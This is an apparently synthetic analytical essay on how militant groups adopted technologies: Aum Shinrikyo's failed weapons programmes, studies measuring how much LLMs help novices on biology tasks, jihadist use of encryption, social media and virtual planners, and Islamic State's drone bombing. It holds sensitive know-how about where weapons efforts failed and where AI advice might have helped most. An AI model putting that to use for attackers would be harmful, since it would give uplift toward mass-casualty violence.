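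Other failures came more from how Aum was run. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reproduces the study's main observations, including that the leaders did most of the key work themselves, which protected secrecy but "significantly limited access to the skill sets available", and that the hierarchy gave money and power to people badly placed to judge the work. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara. Endo, who outranked Tsuchiya but had less technical skill, kept lobbying for biological weapons partly because his standing depended on them. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the sect's chemical and nuclear efforts, likewise blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

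### What an AI adviser could have changed

Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from Aum. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that with AI assistance "similar groups could achieve far more devastating results". It predicts that AI will supply expertise such groups used to lack, by giving step-by-step guidance on designing pathogens, finding materials and spreading the pathogens. It cites the subway attack as evidence and describes Aum as a group with limited expertise. Aum's biological failures would better support an argument about pathogens, because the subway attack used sarin, the part of Aum's work where expertise was least lacking.

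Byman and Subrahmanian, writing for CSIS, take the other view. They point out that Aum had many scientists and engineers, and they list tacit knowledge, laboratory infrastructure, materials and organisational competence among the remaining constraints. They expect AI to bring "incremental enablement", such as faster learning and help with particular problems, but add that even modest gains by determined actors could be dangerous.

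Good advice would probably have prevented some of Aum's mistakes. A competent bacteriologist would have doubted Endo's claim to have made the vaccine strain lethal, and would have insisted on proof before the sect brewed tonnes of it. An expert might also have correctly interpreted the mouse results that confused Nakagawa. Aum could not consult an outside specialist without risking exposure, a problem that AI could also have eased. A group running a model on its own computers can ask it questions without involving anyone else, although the answers are only as good as the model.

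In other cases, a superior ignored good advice, such as Takizawa's about the truck. The sect could have had a proper sprayer if Asahara had been willing to wait two months. Members who had accidentally inhaled the anthrax without falling ill suspected that it was useless, but the releases continued. An AI adviser would have helped in these cases only if Asahara had trusted it over Endo and Murai, both of whom he had promoted for their devotion. Advice also would not have prevented the arrests of 1990 or given the sect more than two days to prepare for the subway attack.

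Bleek calls the failure of Aum's biological weapons effort "over determined", meaning that several obstacles were each enough to cause it. Even with the right bacteria, Aum would probably have struggled to grow them and to spread them without infecting its own members. An adviser would have had to help the sect overcome each of these obstacles. But Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept.

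The record suggests that advice might have made the most difference to the sarin factory, although Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about biology. The sect already had the building, the workers and a chemist who understood the process. It lacked knowledge of industrial engineering, much of which can be written down. Nakagawa believed that Aum would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. If he was right, and if Murai had followed the advice, a tool that shortened the learning by a year or two could have led to far more deaths than the subway attack.

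### Controlled studies with novices

Since 2025, researchers have tested part of this dispute directly by comparing beginners given access to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, with beginners who have only the internet. The difference between the groups measures uplift.

LLMs give novices a large uplift on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had used only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out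 of the models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found a different result for laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently in a laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that modelled how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

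The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Both groups did much worse than expected.

| Share of participants succeeding | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
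| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Cell growing alone, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to establish whether LLMs help people finish the core tasks. The confidence interval for the LLM group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The gap in cell growing narrowly missed statistical significance, though the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 give a modest benefit in the laboratory, and that a fourfold benefit is unlikely.

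The participants' experience partly supports Danzig's point about hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the LLM users came to see the models as somewhat less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

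But the trial also casts doubt on how much of this skill needs a teacher. Biologists usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, and the researchers had expected novices to find it hard, but more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Errors by the models also caused some of the failures. In the DNA task, they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models may well make fewer such errors, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

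The comparison with Aum is loose. Unlike the participants, Endo was not a novice, and the sect had years rather than eight weeks. But the participants started with an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and nobody was looking for them. They could send DNA samples away for checking and get results within a day, whereas Endo's colleagues never established whether what they were spraying was dangerous. Hong and colleagues also split the work into separate tasks, so no participant had to make a product from start to finish. Each participant worked alone, with no Murai to overrule them, so the trial could not measure whether a group with a bad chain of command would follow advice.

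## Encrypted messaging and social media

Aum Shinrikyo's members had to make nearly everything they used, but militants who want to communicate can use products that companies have already made easy for ordinary customers. Even so, militants made little use of strong encryption for more than a decade, then adopted it within two or three years once popular apps included it. Their use of social media developed separately until about 2015, when Islamic State combined the two technologies to direct attackers its members had never met.

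### Mujahideen Secrets

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Older chat services encrypted a message on its way to the company's servers, where police with a court order could still read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the recipient can unscramble the message, so the company cannot read it, though it can usually see who is writing to whom. PGP, a program for encrypting emails and files, has offered end-to-end encryption to anyone with a personal computer since at least the mid-1990s. Robert Graham's *How Terrorists Use Encryption* (2016) explains that PGP's encryption is no weaker than military encryption, and that intelligence agencies generally cannot read the messages unless the user makes a mistake.

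Al-Qaeda released its own encryption program, Mujahideen Secrets, in early 2007 and an update in January 2008. Graham calls it a friendly wrapper around PGP because its developers borrowed the encryption code instead of writing it. Schneier (2008), in *Mujahideen Secrets 2*, complained that nobody had explained why a terrorist would choose the program over PGP, and guessed that terrorists might not trust anything from an American company.

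Some important figures did use the program. Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher who had joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, used it in 2009 to contact operatives in the West. In 2010 an al-Qaeda operative in Pakistan had German recruits trained in it, and the Yemeni branch's English-language magazine, *Inspire*, printed a four-page tutorial. But the program hardly developed. GBH's *Big Data Firm Says It Can Link Snowden Data* (2014) mentions only minor updates in the years after the program's launch.

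Ordinary supporters seem to have used it much less. In *Jihadist Fan Club CryptoCrap*, the pseudonymous security researcher grugq (2014) compared such programs to a football club's branded chat app, which fans install to show loyalty. Most online jihadists stayed on Facebook and Skype, and those who tried the special programs complained that they were hard to use. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues also found the software clunky when they reviewed the tutorial. Awlaki did use it, so grugq goes too far in saying that "the real players don't touch the stuff", but use by a few trained operatives is well short of routine use across a movement.

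Distrust was the other obstacle. The Intercept's *Al Qaeda Files* (2015) quotes a letter in which Osama bin Laden wrote of encryption that "this science is not ours and is not our invention". He thought it risky to send anything dangerous by encrypted email, and relied on couriers. Al-Qaeda's own software might have eased that concern, but rumours spread that it contained backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let outsiders in. Recorded Future (2014), a company that analyses online threats, found some signs of malware in copies of Mujahideen Secrets, though it thought these were probably false alarms.

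Distrust could also push people towards worse methods. Rajib Karim, who worked in a British Airways call centre in Newcastle, plotted with Awlaki in 2009 and 2010 to attack aircraft. Karim had PGP on his computer but apparently didn't use it for his messages. He relied instead on a system of ciphers kept in spreadsheets, which British police called the most sophisticated encryption they had seen in a terrorist case. But he had left a crucial spreadsheet on the computer, and within months police had deciphered his messages and could use them as evidence.

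### Encryption built into ordinary apps

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Recorded Future points out that three jihadist organisations, including the group that became Islamic State, released new encryption programs between September and December that year. This is weak evidence that Snowden caused the change, because one of the three had already released an encryption program in February. Graham also says that al-Qaeda had been moving towards encryption well before the leaks, after the press reported earlier successes by American eavesdroppers.

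The leaks had a bigger effect through technology companies, which hurried to reassure their customers. WhatsApp began introducing end-to-end encryption in November 2014. Militants who used it no longer had to manage encryption keys or study a tutorial. They also blended in with hundreds of millions of other users, whereas Mujahideen Secrets marked its users as jihadists.

Two Islamic State cases from 2015 show how much ease of use mattered. In June the group gave Reda Hame, a French recruit, a few weeks' training in Syria and taught him to pass messages in encrypted files through file-sharing websites. He apparently never used this method, because he forgot the passwords and the names of the websites. Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined the group in Syria, simply used an encrypted messaging app, Surespot. On the morning of an attack in Garland, Texas, that May, he and one of the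 gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages that the FBI could not read.

Telegram, the app that jihadists came to prefer, fits this explanation less well because it encrypts chats end to end only when the user opens a "secret chat". Its main attraction was probably that a group could use one app to broadcast to unlimited numbers through a channel, hold discussions, store large files and message individuals. Fortune (2015) quoted Fred Cate, a security expert at Indiana University, who thought Islamic State had chosen it partly because it was fairly obscure and based outside the United States. Default encryption let militants use WhatsApp securely with little effort, but their move to Telegram owed more to convenience and, at first, to the company's tolerance.

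Violent groups were quick to adopt Telegram. The app appeared in 2013, and one of the Islamic State attackers in Paris downloaded it in November 2015, seven hours before the attacks. The Paris cell still did much of its planning in safe houses and coordinated largely with disposable phones. *The Telegram Chat Software as an Arena of Activity*, by the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, counted 700 new channels linked to Islamic State in March 2016 alone. *Germany-Based Encrypted Messaging App Telegram Emerges As Jihadis' Preferred Communications Platform*, by MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors jihadist media, lists al-Qaeda's branches, the Taliban, Hamas and Hezbollah among the other users.

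Jihadists kept using these apps even though they still distrusted them. When WhatsApp completed its encryption in April 2016, jihadists on Telegram warned one another about its owner, which one of them called "the Israeli Facebook program", according to MEMRI's *Jihadis On Telegram Warn Against New WhatsApp Encryption Feature*. Islamic State's weekly newspaper advised readers against using WhatsApp, Skype and Telegram, as MEMRI's *Article In ISIS Weekly Dissuades Jihadis From Using Telegram, WhatsApp And Skype* reports. The newspaper recommended encryption, preferably developed by jihadists themselves, an approach that had failed to catch on after 2007.

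### From forums to Twitter

Extremists have been meeting online since Louis Beam's bulletin board in 1984. They later used web forums, such as Stormfront for white nationalists and password-protected sites for jihadists. J. M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, told the US Senate in 2015 that a radical jihadist in Peoria, Illinois, might never have met anyone who shared his views in the 1950s, but could now find someone in ten minutes. But forums mostly served people who were already looking for them.

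YouTube, which opened in 2005, let Awlaki reach a wider audience. He posted sermons there and kept a blog, using fluent English and a calm delivery that appealed to beginners as well as committed jihadists. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a research organisation that Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues cite, his videos and writings had influenced about 90 known extremists in the United States and Europe by 2017. Copies of his work kept circulating after an American drone killed him in 2011. He used YouTube mostly to broadcast and did little to build relationships with his viewers there.

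Islamic State used the interactive side of social media more, and its potential audience was much larger. Twitter grew from 54 million users in 2010 to 288 million in 2014, and Facebook from 608 million to nearly 1.4 billion. Islamic State was most successful on Twitter in 2013 and 2014, seven or eight years after the site launched. That is a fairly long adoption lag, although the group's rise in Syria began only in 2013.

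In *The ISIS Twitter Census*, Berger and Morgan (2015) made the most careful estimate of ISIS's following on Twitter. They began with 454 active accounts that they knew supported the group and that each followed no more than 500 others. They then collected every account that these followed, reasoning that any significant supporter would have at least one other supporter as a follower. Collecting the 454 accounts' followers instead would have brought in many journalists, researchers and spies.

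This produced 49,379 accounts. Berger and Morgan removed those that were mainly automated or had more than 50,000 followers, and ranked the rest by how likely they were to belong to supporters. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that about 93 per cent of the top 20,000 belonged to supporters, as did at least 30,000 accounts in the whole collection. They expected at least 16,000 more among 1.9 million other accounts for which they had only partial data, which gave a minimum of 46,000 for the autumn of 2014. The report gives the maximum as 70,000 in one place and 90,000 in another, but Berger and Morgan thought the true number was nearer the minimum.

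Some people had several of the 46,000 accounts, and fewer than 46,000 were active at any one moment, because Twitter was closing accounts and supporters were opening new ones throughout the study. Even the full total was equal to about one in 6,000 of Twitter's active users. The accounts had about 1,000 followers on average, but the median was only 177, and 44 per cent of all followers were in the network that Berger and Morgan had collected. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues multiply the number of accounts by their average following to argue that Islamic State could reach millions of people on Twitter. They may be right, but the calculation doesn't show it, because so many of the followers were accounts in the same network.

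Much of the group's success came from organisation. Between 500 and 2,000 very active accounts posted in short, intense bursts, which pushed their hashtags into Twitter's lists of popular topics, where people who followed no jihadists could see them. Until June 2014, supporters could also install an app that posted the group's messages from thousands of accounts at once. Nearly 42,000 foreigners from more than 120 countries went to join militant groups in Iraq and Syria, and Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to social media. It is unclear how much social media contributed, because many recruits also had friends or relatives who had already gone.

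### Virtual planners

A virtual planner is a group member who directs an attacker over the internet without meeting them. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, who use the term "virtual plotter", describe how Islamic State made these planners part of the division that ran its foreign attacks. The group assigned each planner a region based on nationality, language and knowledge of the culture.

A planner first attracted sympathisers through public posts, then moved promising ones to private messages. Frequent conversation created what Berger calls "remote intimacy", and the planner became a friend as well as a commander. The two discussed targets, timing and methods, and the planner sometimes sent money or introduced the recruit to others. He usually asked for a video pledging loyalty so that the group could claim the attack, and he sometimes stayed in touch until it began.

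Hussain was the first to become internationally known for this. In 2015 he was in contact with plotters in the United States, Britain and Australia, but the authorities caught most of them before they could act. He often approached people through Twitter's private messages, and a single exchange with him could bring a recruit under surveillance. His recruits also left incriminating messages on their phones. Junead Khan planned to attack American airmen in England, and British officers tricked him into handing over his iPhone just before his arrest so that they could get into it. An American drone killed Hussain in August 2015, after British agents had reportedly located him through Surespot.

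Later planners more often used Telegram and other secure apps from the first contact. In July 2016 two men in Germany carried out attacks while messaging Islamic State handlers, and the police had no warning of either. One, Mohammed Daleel, lost his nerve outside a music festival when he saw security checks at the entrance. His handler urged him on and told him to go to a restaurant instead, and Daleel blew himself up outside a nearby wine bar, wounding 15 people. He might well have given up without the handler's encouragement. The other attacker's handler suggested a better plan, using a car, but could not supply the skill it required. The attacker, Riaz Khan, could not drive, so he attacked passengers on a train with a blade.

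Rachid Kassim, a French planner, also brought strangers together. French authorities believe he introduced two men who lived more than 400 miles apart and went on to murder a priest near Rouen in July 2016. That September he connected several women who then tried and failed to set off a car bomb near Notre-Dame in Paris.

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues call this period the breakthrough in their four-stage curve, but most of the plots they list from it failed. The table counts the attack plots they attribute to each planner, excluding a hacking operation by Hussain.

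| Planner | Attack plots listed | Plots that killed a victim | Victims killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junaid Hussain (2015) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rachid Kassim (2016) | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Bahrun Naim, Indonesia (2015–2017) | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Unnamed handlers, Germany (July 2016) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out a neighbour whom one of Hussain's recruits murdered separately from the planned attack. The lists are examples rather than a full record, and some plots are more firmly linked to the planners than others. Still, only three of the 24 plots killed anyone other than an attacker. The deadliest case that Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe elsewhere is the Brussels bombings of March 2016, which killed more than 30 people. The bombers' leader had coordinated with a planner in Syria, but the bombers were a team who knew one another, so the attack is weak evidence of what a planner could do with a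 stranger.

The figures suggest that planners became more effective after Hussain. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues attribute the improvement in Germany mainly to planners' use of end-to-end encryption throughout their contact with recruits. That explanation is only partly convincing, because Hussain also routinely moved his conversations to encrypted apps. His recruits were exposed before the move, when he approached them on Twitter, and after it, when police got hold of their phones. Encryption protects messages in transit but does not protect against informants, searches or suspicious neighbours, and police stopped several of Kassim's recruits even though he used Telegram.

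To know whether planners make attacks more likely to succeed, we would need to compare their recruits with similar people who had no planner. Awlaki's followers offer a rough comparison, which gives no sign that planners helped. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues list the June 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando among the attacks he influenced. It killed 49 people, seven times as many as all the plots in the table combined. However, his influence was only one factor in such attacks, and a list of famous attacks leaves out the many admirers who failed or did nothing. The clearest advantage of using planners was that Islamic State could choose targets and claim attacks without training anyone or moving them across a border.

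### Livestreamed attacks

Militants took up live video much faster than they had taken up encryption. In June 2016 Larossi Abballa, who according to French authorities was in contact with Kassim, killed a police captain and the captain's partner at their home in Magnanville, near Paris. He then held their three-year-old child while broadcasting on Facebook Live, which required only a phone and an account. Facebook had opened the service to most users only that spring, so the adoption lag was a few months at most.

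Attackers with very different beliefs did the same. In March 2019, a white supremacist who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast the shooting on Facebook. The man who attacked the synagogue in Halle that October used Twitch, a site best known for video games. His broadcast worked but his home-made guns jammed, which fits the view that militants master new communication technology sooner than new weapons.

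Live video is also harder for companies to control than recorded propaganda, because they cannot match a new broadcast against a library of known videos. Viewers may also save and repost it before the company reacts. Facebook said in November 2017 that once it knew of a piece of terrorist material, it removed 83 per cent of later copies within an hour of upload, but even a small share of surviving copies can keep a video in circulation.

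### What account removals achieved

Twitter began suspending Islamic State supporters in large numbers in September 2014. By January 2015 it had suspended only 678 of the 20,000 accounts Berger and Morgan studied, or 3.4 per cent, but these included many of the ones that mattered most. The suspended accounts had about twice as many followers as the others and posted about three times as often. When Berger and Morgan tried to rebuild their collection in February, starting from 550 accounts, the same filtering left just under 25,000, compared with 43,538 the first time. Supporters were also spending much more of their effort on promoting replacement accounts.

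Pressure increased greatly over the next two years. Twitter said it suspended about 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and the end of 2017. Conway, Khawaja, Lakhani and colleagues (2018), in *Disrupting Daesh*, measured the effect from February to April 2017. They used software to search for jihadist accounts, had analysts check the results, and recorded when Twitter suspended each account. They compared 722 accounts that supported Islamic State with 451 that supported other jihadist groups, including the Taliban, al-Shabaab and the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham.

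| | Pro-Islamic State, 2014 | Pro-Islamic State, 2017 | Other jihadists, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 20,000 | 722 | 451 |
| Share suspended during the study | 3.4% | 63% | 36% |
| Suspended within five days of opening | not measured | over 25% | under 1% |
| Median followers | 177 | 14 | about 13 times as many as pro-Islamic State |

The true loss in 2017 was probably higher, because Twitter removed some accounts before the researchers could record them. Conway and Lakhani estimated it at above 90 per cent in *Islamic State’s Twitter network is decimated*. The comparison with 2014 is inexact because Berger and Morgan also missed accounts that appeared and disappeared while they were collecting data. They saw nearly 18,000 further suspensions in their wider collection, many of which they thought involved Islamic State.

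Islamic State was also losing its territory by 2017, which may have discouraged supporters whatever Twitter did. This is unlikely to explain everything, because Twitter treated other jihadists' accounts more leniently in the same months and they kept far larger followings. Those accounts were a convenience sample, so the figures may not represent all such accounts. A later study by the same team found the same pattern. Twitter suspended 94 per cent of the pro-Islamic State accounts in that study but only 23 per cent of those supporting Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham and 10 per cent of those supporting the Taliban, according to a case study in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research.

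Islamic State's remaining supporters on Twitter turned to disposable accounts. On 3 April 2017 Conway and colleagues found 153 accounts spreading that day's official propaganda, 50 of them created that evening for the purpose. By midnight the next day only about a third of the 153 were still active, but supporters had opened a similar number of new ones for the next batch of propaganda. The accounts mostly linked to material on other sites, and about 30 per cent of the links the researchers sampled from February to early April still worked on 12 April. Removals had therefore destroyed a community on Twitter but had not stopped supporters from distributing propaganda there.

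Much of that community moved to Telegram. This reduced its audience, because newcomers had to give a phone number and often needed an invitation that soon expired. Conway and colleagues suggest that those who joined may have been more committed, and Berger and Morgan had warned in 2015 that isolating supporters might speed up their radicalisation. These are reasonable worries, but neither study measured radicalisation or attacks. *Trucks, Knives, Bombs, Whatever* examined 98 pro-Islamic State channels that shared instructional material on Telegram in the second half of 2017. It found that their administrators also took material from outside the group's own literature.

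Telegram eventually acted too. It said it was closing about 70 Islamic State channels a day in March 2017 and 422 a day in early 2018. We do not know how many channels existed, so we cannot tell what share of them Telegram closed.

### Young members and familiar tools

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues argue that Islamic State benefited from having many young followers who already knew social media well. The plots partly support this. Hussain had been a hacker before he joined, and the recruits he and Kassim directed included a 15-year-old, a 17-year-old and several people in their late teens or early twenties. They needed no training to send messages or broadcast video, whereas the IRA's engineers spent years learning to make a mortar.

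Familiarity with particular products probably explains much of the speed of first use, and that familiarity depended on how many people already used each product. Youth alone does not explain the speed, because many of al-Qaeda's online supporters before 2013 were presumably young too, and they struggled with Mujahideen Secrets. Organisation probably explains more of what Islamic State achieved afterwards. Supporters of other jihadist groups also used Twitter, but Islamic State did much better, and its coordinated bursts of posts and regional system of planners required organisation.

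Supporters also brought careless habits with them. Berger and Morgan found that 292 of the 20,000 accounts they studied had revealed their location in at least one recent post, a rate not far below that of ordinary users. In December 2014 Islamic State announced a ban on iPhones in its territory for security reasons, but two months later the share of its Twitter supporters using iPhones had fallen by only one percentage point.

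## Drones

Consumer drones, like messaging apps, are designed to be easy for beginners to use. Militants still had to turn them into weapons, but this took much less work than making a mortar or a nerve agent. Even so, Islamic State took about three years to go from its first drones to regular bombing, and most groups that have since attacked with drones started several years after that.

### Plans and failures before cheap drones

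Militants thought about drones long before they could use them. *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) traces the idea to 1973, when the Jewish Defense League, a US militant group, discussed bombing the Soviet mission to the United Nations with a "drone airplane". Aum Shinrikyo experimented unsuccessfully with helicopters in 1993 or 1994, depending on the account. Osama bin Laden talked about attacking the 2001 G8 summit in Italy with a drone, but al-Qaeda chose a more familiar technology. In 2002 the Colombian army seized nine drones from a camp of the FARC, a Marxist rebel group.

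The aircraft were a large part of the problem. Rezwan Ferdaus, an American, planned to fly three drones full of explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol, and described the plan to FBI agents posing as members of al-Qaeda. His aircraft needed a long runway, could not carry much and were hard to keep stable. An aeronautics expert said the idea of one diving into the Pentagon at the push of a button was "kind of a joke". Chávez and Swed point out that later commercial drones removed these obstacles, because they take off vertically, steady themselves and can follow a preset route.

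Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, had less need to wait for the consumer market because Iran supplied it. *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (2016), by Don Rassler of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, dates the group's first drone flight across Israel's border to 2004. It also reports that Hezbollah dropped two small bombs from a drone in Syria in August 2016, which no terrorist group had done before. The drone seems to have been a modified commercial model. Iran's support gave Hezbollah an early start, but the group used drones mostly for reconnaissance and took twelve years to drop bombs from one.

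Chávez and Swed write in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* that only the more capable groups used drones until about 2013. Commercial models then improved so quickly that many other groups could use drones too. Islamic State's favourite was the Phantom, a popular hobby drone from the Chinese company DJI. Such drones cost a few hundred dollars.

### Islamic State's programme

In June 2013 Iraqi authorities raided three chemical workshops and found toy planes. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, treats this as the first publicised discovery of an Islamic State drone. Chávez and Swed also date the programme to 2013, while Dass writes that the group bought and flew drones from 2014, to scout and to film propaganda. On either date, the group first used drones within about a year of the improvement in consumer models. It later used them to correct the aim of its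 mortars and to guide suicide drivers through Mosul.

Captured documents show how the group managed this work. Vera Mironova, a researcher travelling with an Iraqi military unit, obtained 21 documents, all apparently from 2015, from a building in Mosul, and the Combating Terrorism Center (2017) published an analysis of them. After each flight, operators had to fill in a four-page form that covered the type of mission, the crew, the location, the route and whether the mission had succeeded, and included checklists of equipment and tools. Two of the six mission types on the form were attacks. The drone unit belonged to a brigade under the Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development and collected forms from more than one province. In October 2015 a provincial governor asked the committee to give his aviation unit "whatever they need from you".

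The group was therefore routinely using drones to scout and film at least a year before it killed anyone with one, when it still only hoped to use them for bombing. But only two of the documents were completed forms, and both recorded training flights, so the documents are better evidence of how the group wanted its pilots to work than of how well they flew.

The first deaths came in October 2016, when Kurdish soldiers brought down a drone in Iraq and took it back to their base, where a bomb hidden inside it killed two of them. The Combating Terrorism Center observed that this kind of booby trap would work only occasionally. January 2017 is a better date for effective use, because that month the group released a video of quadcopters dropping small bombs on vehicles and crowds with fair accuracy. The discovery lag was short for a secret weapon. The documents show that the group was planning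 in 2015 to bomb from the air, and the public learned of the documents in January 2017, just as the bombing began.

Islamic State's drone bombings peaked at between 60 and more than 100 a month across Iraq and Syria. Rassler dates the peak to the spring of 2017, although the analyses he cites for the monthly figures appeared in February. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that 70 drones flew within 24 hours during the battle for Mosul, with 12 overhead at once. He said the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt" and the troops could respond only with small arms. The bombing continued until at least June, when a soldier near Raqqa, Syria, said his unit expected 15 or 16 attacks a day.

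Even so, the drones killed few people. Military officials believed the bombings killed more than a dozen. Two months at the lower rate would already mean 120 attacks, so the great majority killed nobody. The number of injuries is less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was treating at least ten victims a day, which would pass that total within a week. The drones had a larger effect on how people behaved. One resident of Mosul said nobody could leave the house without constantly checking the sky.

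### Buyers, workshops and munitions

Islamic State bought most of its drone equipment on the open market through people in other countries. The best-documented buyer was Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who worked with the virtual planner Junaid Hussain and ran technology companies in Wales with his brother. Between October 2014 and August 2015 Sujan's network bought drone, rocket and surveillance-detection parts from at least nine American and Canadian companies, often under false names such as Peter Soren. On 24 March 2015 he ordered the same $1,376.09 batch of drone parts from one company twelve times and had them sent to Sanliurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that Islamic State held.

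Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, writes that the group seems to have wanted those parts for a project to counter American drones, so they were probably not for the quadcopters that bombed Mosul. After a drone strike killed Sujan in Syria in December 2015, his brother allegedly set up a new company in Spain and used it to send drones and components to the group. Spanish police arrested the brother in September 2017.

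Conflict Armament Research, which had inspected the group's weapons factories, traced the supply of nine drones recovered in the field. It found sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, none of which Sujan's network is known to have used. Several of the drones had been bought in one country and activated in another before fighters flew them in Iraq or Syria. One, bought through an Indian website in August 2016, was activated that November, apparently in Britain, and turned up in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards. Rassler counts at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Closing down one supplier would therefore have made little difference, and the arrests of late 2015 came more than a year before the peak.

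The group's workshops fitted the quadcopters with a simple release mechanism that an industry expert said a "sophisticated high schooler could put together". The drones mostly dropped small grenades, with tails made from whatever material was available. Rassler credits centralised manufacturing with enabling the group to build a fleet of these modified drones.

These drone operations were cheap. Financial records from Mosul show spending of thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the Pentagon began a $700 million emergency programme to find defences. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the Pentagon also wanted protection against drones from Iran, China and Hezbollah. But it shows why other groups might have found the method attractive.

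### Decline in 2017

Reported sightings of Islamic State drones fell to seven in September 2017. Over the summer, American aircraft had destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for the programme. Since the spring, troops had received more jammers and other equipment for disabling drones. DJI had programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria, and then restricted any drone whose owner had not activated new software. Islamic State was also losing its cities, including Mosul.

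No one can say exactly how much each of these contributed, but the timing gives some indication. Reports of DJI's no-fly zones appeared in April, yet the bombing near Raqqa was still intense in June, so the zones cannot have stopped it quickly. Fighters had reportedly found ways around an earlier attempt to close the airspace over Mosul, and some of their drones were home-made. The steep fall in bombing coincided with the airstrikes and the loss of territory.

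The episode is a useful test of expert judgement. In October 2016 Rassler rated an attack by a single drone as moderately probable, with low to moderate consequences, and wrote that drones had not significantly altered any conflict. Within four months drones were disrupting one of the largest battles of the war. He had warned that several drones flown together would be more dangerous, and his view of how many people a single drone would kill held up well. But his assessment gave little sign of how quickly attacks would increase.

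### The second wave

Other groups soon copied the idea. In August 2017, the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, wounded two Turkish soldiers with a modified commercial drone. That October, Mexican authorities arrested four men who had a drone rigged with an explosive. In a 2019 master's thesis, *The Exploration of Terrorist's Use of Unmanned Aerial System*, Genest argued that drones were still at the "early adopter" stage and predicted that their use would soon increase significantly.

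That prediction was right. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, including militias, gangs and cartels. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but its figures suggest that growth may have slowed. Only 58 of the groups used drones for the first time in 2025, compared with an average of about 100 a year over the previous four years, if nearly all the other 411 began in that period. However, some first attacks from 2025 may still come to light.

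The war in Ukraine made first-person-view (FPV) drones common. The pilot wears goggles that show what the drone's camera sees, and usually flies the drone straight into the target. This is more precise than dropping a grenade from a quadcopter and can hit a moving vehicle, but it destroys the drone and takes more skill. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that innovations from Ukraine are making it easier for militants to attack in greater numbers, faster and from further away.

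#### The Sahel and Nigeria

African groups adopted drones later than those in the Middle East (Daily Maverick, 2025), but some then progressed quickly. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) recorded 245 drone incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, began in September 2023 by dropping bombs on a militia camp in central Mali. By February 2025 it was flying FPV drones in Burkina Faso, and in April it attacked an army post in Togo. Since mid-2025 it has kept up the pace of its attacks but shown no important new ability. It mostly drops bombs, perhaps because a drone that returns can be reused.

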